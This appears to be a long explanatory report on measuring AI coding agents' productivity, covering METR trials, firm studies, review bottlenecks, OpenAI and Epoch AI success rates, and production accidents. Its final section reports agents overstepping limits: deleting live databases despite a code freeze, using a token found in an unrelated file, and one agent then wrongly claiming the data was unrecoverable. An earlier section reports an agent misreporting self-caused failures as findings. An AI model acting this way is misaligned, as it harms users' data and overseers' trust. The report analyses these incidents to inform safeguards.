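METR began a new trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Of the 57 developers, ten had taken part in the earlier trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Together, the two groups supplied over 800 tasks from 143 repositories.

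| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Time for a two-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 2 h 23 min |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1 h 38 min |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1 h 55 min |

METR's post reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, which means that tasks took 18% less time, though several retellings have taken it for a slowdown. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so even at face value the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time.

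METR (2026) questions the figures because a growing share of developers said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had picked themselves. The developers who expect the most from AI were therefore the most likely to stay out of the trial. Some of them may have stayed out because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour in the earlier trial.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One of them avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had one job like that and three that take two hours either way, all four would take 26 hours without AI and 8 with it, a saving of 69%. If the developer submitted only the three ordinary jobs, METR would measure no saving.

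Agents also made measurements of how long tasks took unreliable. A developer who sets an agent to work on one task and turns to another while it runs can't easily say how long either took, and running several agents at once makes this harder. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

The missing people and tasks both make AI look less useful than it was, so METR thinks its figures probably understate the time saved. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how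 much more.

Some developers also told METR that they had started doing different kinds of tasks, the kinds agents are good at, a problem that better timing wouldn't solve. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, which is how valuable a developer's team or leadership would find the work. A chart of test results that takes an hour with an agent instead of a day by hand is made about eight times as fast, but the gain in value is small if nobody needed the chart enough to make it by hand.

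### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 on one task

METR considered several replacements for this design. It could pay more for shorter and more intensive experiments, give everybody the same task, or assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from withholding tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud dated November 30, describes a pilot of that last idea, in which everyone gets AI. Only the model was randomly assigned, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model for a particular purpose.

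People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The two models were released about four months apart.

The design deals with the problems of the previous trial. Participants don't have to give up AI, they don't choose the task, and the measure of success is a running time that a computer can record. Counting active human time also avoids having to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone, but the result then describes people's time rather than how long the whole job took.

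But the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 made people about 3.6 times as fast as they would be unaided if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed on this task, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference. The pilot also covers a single task, which suits agents unusually well because they can try a change, time the script and keep whatever helps. Few jobs in an ordinary software company have such a clear measure of success. METR labels the note as an unpolished update that has had less review than its research posts, and it's best read as a promising test of a method. It doesn't establish how much faster a company gets when its programmers switch models, since other people still have to handle the programmers' work.

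### How to compare firms that adopt at different times

Researchers can't easily order hundreds of companies to adopt agents or do without them, so economists use differences in when companies adopted them. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover code activity on GitHub, tasks and projects in the planning tool Jira, calendars, staff information, and the use of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code).

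Their method is a staggered difference-in-differences design, which two invented firms can illustrate. Firm A adopts agents in April, and its pull requests rise from 200 to 260 a month, or 30%. Firm B doesn't adopt agents, and its pull requests rise from 50 to 55 a month over the same period, or 10%. Something other than agents must have caused the rise at Firm B, perhaps a busy season across the industry, and it presumably affected Firm A too. Subtracting B's 10% from A's 30% leaves 20 percentage points to attribute to agents. The method compares percentage changes, so it doesn't matter that A started with four times as many pull requests.

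The design is "staggered" because Firm B may adopt agents later, say in October, and become a second case. Firm A is then no longer a good comparison. Suppose A's pull requests rise by another 15% that autumn because its developers are still getting better at using agents, while B's rise by 15% because it has just adopted them. The subtraction gives zero, although agents helped both firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of design within one company and checked its results with methods that compare each adopter only with people who have not adopted yet.

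The comparison assumes that A would have grown like B if it hadn't adopted agents. That would be wrong if, for instance, A bought agents because it was about to launch a big new product. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. This is plausible, but it is still an assumption, and METR avoided needing one like it by using coin flips.

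### More code but hardly more finished work

Chen and Stratton looked separately at coding assistants and at agents.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

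These are averages over whole firms, including employees who never touched the tools, so a regular user probably gained more.

To measure finished work, they counted the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira. A task counts as resolved once its code is in use, which is much closer to what a company wants than a pull request is. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but chance could explain the increases, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%.

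An increase of 8 or 10% in finished work would still fit the data, and many companies would be glad to have it. But the data rule out a 30% increase to match the 30% increase in code.

Chen and Stratton checked whether the tasks got bigger, since a team that uses agents to take on larger tasks could accomplish more without finishing more of them. They trained a program to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted length didn't change. Their count of finished tasks would still miss improvements that nobody enters in Jira, such as a small repair that a developer asks an agent to make in passing.

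Firms could also use agents to produce the same output with fewer people, but there was little sign of this by March 2026. Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment after adopting agents. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

A study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarized in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it, though with much larger numbers. Tools that complete code as a person types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers with AI started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases than developers without it. Individual GitHub users and whole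 companies are too different to compare the sizes directly, but in both cases most of the gain had gone by the time the software was released.

### The review bottleneck

For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

Limited review time can cancel out the gains from faster coding. Suppose a team's developers open 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 105. If agents raise the number opened to 123, finished work rises by only 5%, and 18 pull requests join the queue every week. If each review also takes 10% longer, because the changes are less familiar or need more correction, the reviewers get through only about 95 a week. The team then finishes less than it did before it had agents, even though measures of coding output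 have gone up.

Review is therefore a bottleneck partly because there is more code to review and partly because the code needs more attention, which reduces how much reviewers can get through. The longer reviews are unsurprising given METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests.

Awan (2026), which appeared at the software engineering conference ESEM in October, reaches a different conclusion about review. The study used the AIDev dataset to follow 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents arrived, and examined whether people who work with agents become complacent. It found little sign of complacency on 11 measures of how they code, test and review. Their pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%, their testing habits improved slightly, and their coding effort stayed about the same.

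Reviews did become faster, less detailed and more permissive. Awan attributes this decline, which looks like complacency, to wider trends in software development, because reviews by 228 developers in repositories where agents had not been active changed in the same way. Subtracting one change from the other, as with Firms A and B, leaves little difference that could be due to agents.

This is a good warning against studies that look only at developers who use agents, but it is a weaker argument against the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton also compare adopters with firms that had not adopted, so a trend that affected every firm would cancel out of their estimates. The two studies also cover different settings. A volunteer maintainer with too many pull requests can skim or ignore them, while a company may require someone to approve each change before it goes to customers.

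The comparison group may also have been exposed to agents, because AIDev misses agent-written code that developers submit under their own names. If some of Awan's 228 developers unknowingly reviewed agent-written changes, or used AI to write their reviews, AI would account for part of the "wider trends". The study can separate the effect of a visible agent in the repository from other changes in 2025, but not from the general spread of AI.

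### A company that doubled its pull requests

Whether the bottleneck lasts depends on how firms respond to it, and He and colleagues studied the response of one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

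The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their median size also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. In He and colleagues' main estimate, adopting AI and using it more multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. Starting to use the tools raised pull requests by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The gain from heavier use is hard to interpret, since productive developers may use AI more simply because they have more work to do. The stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, put the average gain at roughly 14 to 18%, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate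 the effect, because output rose steeply for everyone in early 2026 and the methods count that rise as a general change over time, not an effect of AI.

The benefit also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects in early 2025. It fits less well with METR's later trial, where developers from newer and smaller projects seem to have gained less than those returning from the earlier study, but that trial is too unreliable to be strong evidence against the pattern.

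Code review came under strain because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company responded mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
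| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so people were still reviewing more of them than before. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% to 32% of the total.

### Is the bottleneck temporary?

The company's experience suggests that a review queue needn't last. He et al. say that their company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than by reviewing faster. Pull requests labeled as AI-written still took about 20% longer than others to get from a person's first review to a merge. Any firm can quickly choose to let an AI reviewer approve some pull requests on its own. In the team with 123 pull requests a week and time to review 95, approving a third this way leaves 82 for people, and the queue disappears.

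The harder question is whether firms can reduce human review without causing problems later. The early signs from this company are reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse measures miss outages, faults that take a year to surface, and code that slowly becomes harder to change. In public projects, agents' merged code has needed somewhat more fixing than people's. At the company, the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer also rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, a faster increase than for any other kind. The researchers can't tell whether the bugs were old ones that developers finally had time to fix or new ones in AI-written code.

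It is also unclear whether the doubling produced more finished work. Chen and Stratton found that a firm can have many more pull requests but only slightly more finished work. He and colleagues could not repeat that comparison because they had no data from the company's task tracker.

Better models might make developers faster by writing code that needs less correction. If so, output should jump when a new model arrives, but such jumps have been hard to see so far. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of three Claude releases between September 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence, because few developers still worked without AI by then (only 36 after the last release), and if a better model also improved the AI reviewers, it would have helped both groups.

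Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard of what happened after a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. For about two and a half weeks, its users had to go back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, and the rate at which their work got merged barely changed. The article also reports that starting to use a coding agent raised merged work far more than moving to a better model did.

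That result is compatible with METR's 1.8-fold speed-up. METR timed people on a task with no reviewer, where a better model helps at every step. In a company, a developer who finishes the code sooner still has to wait for a colleague to review it. Two and a half weeks is also a short period, and the developers lost less by going back to Opus 4.8 because it was newer than the model in METR's pilot.

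Firms may gain more from having time to reorganize their work than from new models. He and colleagues compare agents with the spread of office computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, when productivity rose only after companies had reorganized their work around the machines. Most firms in Chen and Stratton's data can't have had agents for much more than a year by March 2026, and many probably still used their 2024 review process. Demirer, in Eastwood's article, expects AI to take over some of the later stages of development as it improves. In the meantime, he suggests smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

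This evidence suggests that the shortage of reviewers is temporary, at least in companies willing to let AI approve routine changes, so Chen and Stratton's 12% ceiling may not be permanent. But another constraint may then replace review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at four app stores, where the number of new apps has climbed since early 2025 but downloads and user reviews have not. Most of the additional apps seem to have few or no users.

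## Agents given the daily work of OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI have each tried to measure how often agents finish the jobs they are given, using their own staff's work. Merge rates and app downloads are poor guides to this. OpenAI studied tasks that its researchers were already handing to agents. Epoch AI gave agents eleven tasks that its employees do regularly and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees.

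### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, has the latest figures. OpenAI estimates that in October, without human intervention, its agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

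OpenAI had explained its method on September 6, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks come from the ordinary work of its research organization, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure as well as scientists. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The time a person would need for each task is an estimate, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI updated the method for its comparison of March with October, so some of these details may have changed.

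Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could greatly change the measured success rate. If agents attempt 200 tasks and succeed at 46 of the 100 with clear outcomes, the reported rate is 46%, but the rate for all 200 could be anything from 23% to 73%. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, since agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check.

The requirement that nobody steps in has the opposite effect, because a success doesn't count as unaided if the agent needed even one correction. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of tasks alone, they would have finished at least 70% with or without help. This estimate is rough, given the change of method, but it suggests that many of the remaining tasks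 succeeded with help.

### What the rise since March means

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not fully explain the increase. Such a change can have a large effect. If agents' success rates stay at 79% on one kind of task and 25% on another, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% when the easier kind grows from 10% to 40% of the work.

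OpenAI's September report contains some evidence of such a shift. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, which agents do well. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate within each band if those tasks were harder than their estimated hours suggest. Models improved a great deal on fixed sets of tasks over the same months, so better models very probably account for part of the rise, though how much is unclear.

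The two bands also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If the typical tasks in them take three and six hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months that Faisal reported for METR's tasks. The horizons differ much more in length, since Faisal estimated that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week, some 17 times the October figure.

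Part of that gap comes from what each organization counts. METR writes its tasks so that an agent can finish them alone, while a researcher at OpenAI may type a vague request and expect to clarify it later. OpenAI may also have estimated how long a job would take someone who already knows its software, which would make the same job look shorter. And some of the agents OpenAI used in October ran on weaker models. The comparison doesn't show that METR's horizons are wrong, but a manager who used them to predict how often agents finish ordinary work unaided would greatly overestimate it.

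### Monitoring a run and serving a model

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI estimates that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and serving code sends those requests to the machines and returns the answers to users.

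More has to go right in writing serving code than in monitoring a training run. Someone monitoring a run watches measurements such as the model's error rate, looks for crashes and reports anything odd. Many of the warning signs are the same from one run to the next. Serving code has to produce correct answers, respond quickly and fit into the memory of particular processors, all at once. Some of its faults appear only when thousands of people are using the system, so an agent may have no quick way to find them. Agents have had trouble with efficiency elsewhere. Carlini's C compiler produced slow programs, and in the AIDev data, projects merged fewer performance improvements than bug fixes.

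Engineers may also step in sooner when an agent is working on serving code, because a mistake there can reach customers. The 25% excludes the tasks where they step in, even though the agent might have finished some of them alone.

The 79% success rate may be less impressive than it looks. If three quarters of checks find nothing wrong, an agent that reported every run as healthy would be right 75% of the time while catching no faults. A team using an agent for monitoring needs to know both how many real faults it catches and how many false alarms it raises, which a single success rate doesn't show.

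Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of serving-code tasks. This overstates the problem, since the 75% probably includes tasks that agents finished with some help. The headline also describes the work as "core software engineering", but serving a large model is a specialized job, and agents' success at it is a poor guide to how well they would fix an ordinary bug.

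### What OpenAI's researchers think of the agents

Agents that often need help can still be very useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. EconoTimes notes that the increase partly reflects a move to more expensive models and changes in how the agents run, so researchers didn't necessarily give agents four times as much work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

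OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This may be a poor measure of the agents' value, because respondents didn't have to give anything up, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by 39 percentage points. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers were more critical, complaining about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

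Researchers' behavior is better evidence than the survey. Through 2026, they posted fewer and fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked those questions instead. One team stopped holding its help sessions. Troubleshooting suits agents, as fixing the Base64 bug did, because the result of a repair is visible at once.

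OpenAI has an interest in these results, because it sells the agents it is evaluating and announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It deserves credit for publishing the 25% and the complaints. But outsiders can't see the tasks to check whether its classifier judged them correctly, so the differences between kinds of work are probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

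### Figures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other developers measure human involvement in different ways. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised.

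| Company | Figure | Share of what | Can a person help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave to agents | No |
| Google DeepMind | about 12% | Code changes | No |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work, weighted by human working time | Yes |

OpenAI counts only work that somebody chose to delegate, so the table does not show that its agents are four times as independent as Google's. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would finish 23% of all such tasks alone. Anthropic's figure has the further weakness of relying partly on ratings by Claude itself.

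METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

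### Epoch AI's eleven tasks

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell an agent, has published more than OpenAI about what went wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of agents on work that Epoch's staff do regularly. The tasks fall into five categories, and most are not programming. They include designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to use tools and find the relevant background themselves, as an employee would.

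Epoch AI grades each result against a rubric that lists what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. The score is the share of rubric items the work meets, and 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the agent. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first among six models, each averaging 65%.

That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The items the agents met may also have been the easier ones. For instance, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

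If a rubric has ten items and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per item, it will do so about 60% of the time. Real items are not independent, since one bad decision can spoil several of them, but an agent's average score can still rise a long way before people can stop checking its work.

The scoring also differs from FrontierCode's, which gives zero to a patch that fails any blocker. If Epoch AI treated every rubric item as a blocker, all the scores in its October test would be zero. So although the 65% in that test is higher than the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, 49.1%, it doesn't show that agents are better at research and design than at programming.

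### What the agents got wrong

The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own limit had caused them.

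This kind of fault is harder to notice than a crash, because a report with a false conclusion can read as well as a correct one. To find it, a colleague would have to open the failed runs and work out why they were empty, which takes a good part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

In the other example, which concerns style, Fable 5.1 received many of Epoch AI's published graphics as examples and had to design a new one. It crammed in so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple chart. The agent had little trouble producing a chart but was bad at deciding what to leave out, which a course designer has to do for every lesson. METR's researchers also found agents weaker where the work depended on judgment.

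Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

### How far Epoch AI's result applies elsewhere

With only eleven tasks, a model whose score on one task rises from 30% to 90% gains more than 5 points on its average, so small differences between models mean little. The small number of tasks also makes the failure on every one less conclusive. If agents could do a fifth of Epoch AI's work to the required standard, they would still have about a 9% chance of failing all eleven tasks if the tasks were picked at random.

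Graders who know the house style notice faults that a stranger would miss, and an employer needs work that fits with its other publications. But these graders also mark down some things that would be acceptable at another organization. A new employee would probably miss some of the same conventions in the first week and learn them from colleagues' corrections.

A competent person might not score 100% either. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If a typical Epoch AI employee would meet 90% of the rubric under a colleague's strict marking, then the agents, at 65%, trail ordinary human work by 25 percentage points rather than 35. Their score would still be too low for anyone to publish the results unchecked.

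Epoch AI also removes tasks once agents can do them. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the easiest tasks keep being removed, agents will keep scoring below the standard even as they take over more of the work. The effect was small in October, since adding the charting task back with a full score would have raised the average only from 65% to about 68%.

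## Agents that damaged live systems

An average score counts every failure equally, however much damage it does. People can send back a poor chart or revert a bad merge, but companies also let agents work on live systems that customers are using, where a mistake can do damage before anyone notices. Enough information is public to reconstruct three accidents that happened between July 2025 and April 2026.

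### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app for it on Replit, where people can make an app by describing it to an agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles.

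The agent could reach this data because Replit used one database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation. After some database queries returned empty results, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

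It also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function had worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had panicked and ignored instructions. Such statements are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation that may not be true. This agent had also just given a confident wrong answer about the backups.

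Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within three days he announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a code freeze.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in mid-December. The agent chose to delete the system's environment and build it again, and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also didn't need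 a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer inquired about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false.

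Amazon's statement doesn't describe the task or how AWS restored the service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the statement neither confirms nor denies the deletion.

Both explanations can be true. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a different choice by the agent probably would have too. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But an agent chooses which commands to run, so an engineer can authorize a repair without knowing that it will begin with a deletion. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which is sensible under either explanation.

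### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

The best-documented accident of 2026 happened on Friday, April 24, at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, the model used to build Carlini's C compiler.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway required no confirmation, and a single request from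 the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

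In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the accident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

Crane says Railway gave every token full power over an account. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make this option obvious. Neither company disputes that a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

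Newer models have made similar mistakes. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a report on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July. That time, backups restored only part of the data.

### One accident in 10,000 tasks

Suppose an agent takes a destructive action once in every 10,000 tasks. This will almost certainly not happen during a 200-task benchmark, but a company that gives agents 1,000 tasks a day should expect it about every ten days. If p is the probability of a destructive action in each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

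| Number of tasks | Time at 1,000 tasks a day | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 5 hours | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 63% |
| 30,000 | 30 days | 95% |

A benchmark run without accidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe. After n tasks with no accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/n. For 200 tasks that limit is 1.5%, and at that rate an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would cause about 15 accidents a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without an accident.

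A benchmark score would hardly show an accident even if one happened during testing. If an agent deletes a database in one of 200 tasks, its success rate falls by half a percentage point, the same as if it had misnamed a function. The deletion might not even count as a failure, because benchmarks usually give the agent a disposable copy of a system, where deleting everything and starting again is harmless and may be a good way to pass the tests. An agent could therefore score well with a habit that would cause an outage on a live system.

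Averages are also a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking. If an agent saves half an hour per task, it saves 5,000 hours over 10,000 tasks, and a company still saves 4,600 hours if one accident takes 400 hours to repair. But a small firm that permanently lost three months of its customers' bookings might go out of business, however much time the agent had saved. Companies therefore have good reason to limit how bad an accident can get as well as how often one happens.

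### What the usual precautions cost

Written instructions are the weakest precaution. Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't work, and Crane says Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules both failed. An instruction can also disappear when the harness shortens the record of a long job. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes this happening to an assistant called OpenClaw. Its user had told it to propose emails for deletion without removing any, but the shortened record left that out, and OpenClaw erased over 200 of them. Engineers' ordinary precautions work whether or not the model follows its instructions, but each one restricts what the agent can do alone or adds work for people.

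The Replit accident could not have happened if the agent had had access only to a test database. Replit now gives each published app its own live database, separate from the one used in development. But an agent confined to a test system can't investigate a fault that appears only with live data, and somebody has to move its work to the live system. When a Replit user publishes an app, the platform applies changes in the tables to the live database but doesn't copy some other parts, such as stored functions.

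PocketOS had a separate test system, but the token worked on both the test and live systems. A credential limited to the test system would have prevented the deletion. The agent would have had to stop and ask for help, and the job would have counted as a failure under OpenAI's measure of unaided success. Such limits also work only if the agent cannot access a stronger credential, and the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job.

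Agents can do some jobs almost as well under strict limits. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Kiro team at AWS. Only 3.1% of its tool calls do anything other than read information. When an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent wrote a diagnosis and recommended next steps within 14 minutes, so the engineer on duty only had to read them and decide what to do. An agent that has to make the repair itself needs much more access.

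An agent that only gives advice can still do harm if people act on that advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in March that Amazon's retail website had crashed because of inaccurate advice that an agent took from an old wiki.

Backups and delayed deletion restrict the agent least, because it can act and a person can undo the result. They take up storage, and someone has to keep the copies where the agent's credentials don't work. They can't undo a password leak or recover the time lost in an outage. PocketOS recovered all its data, but its customers still spent a Saturday working without the data.

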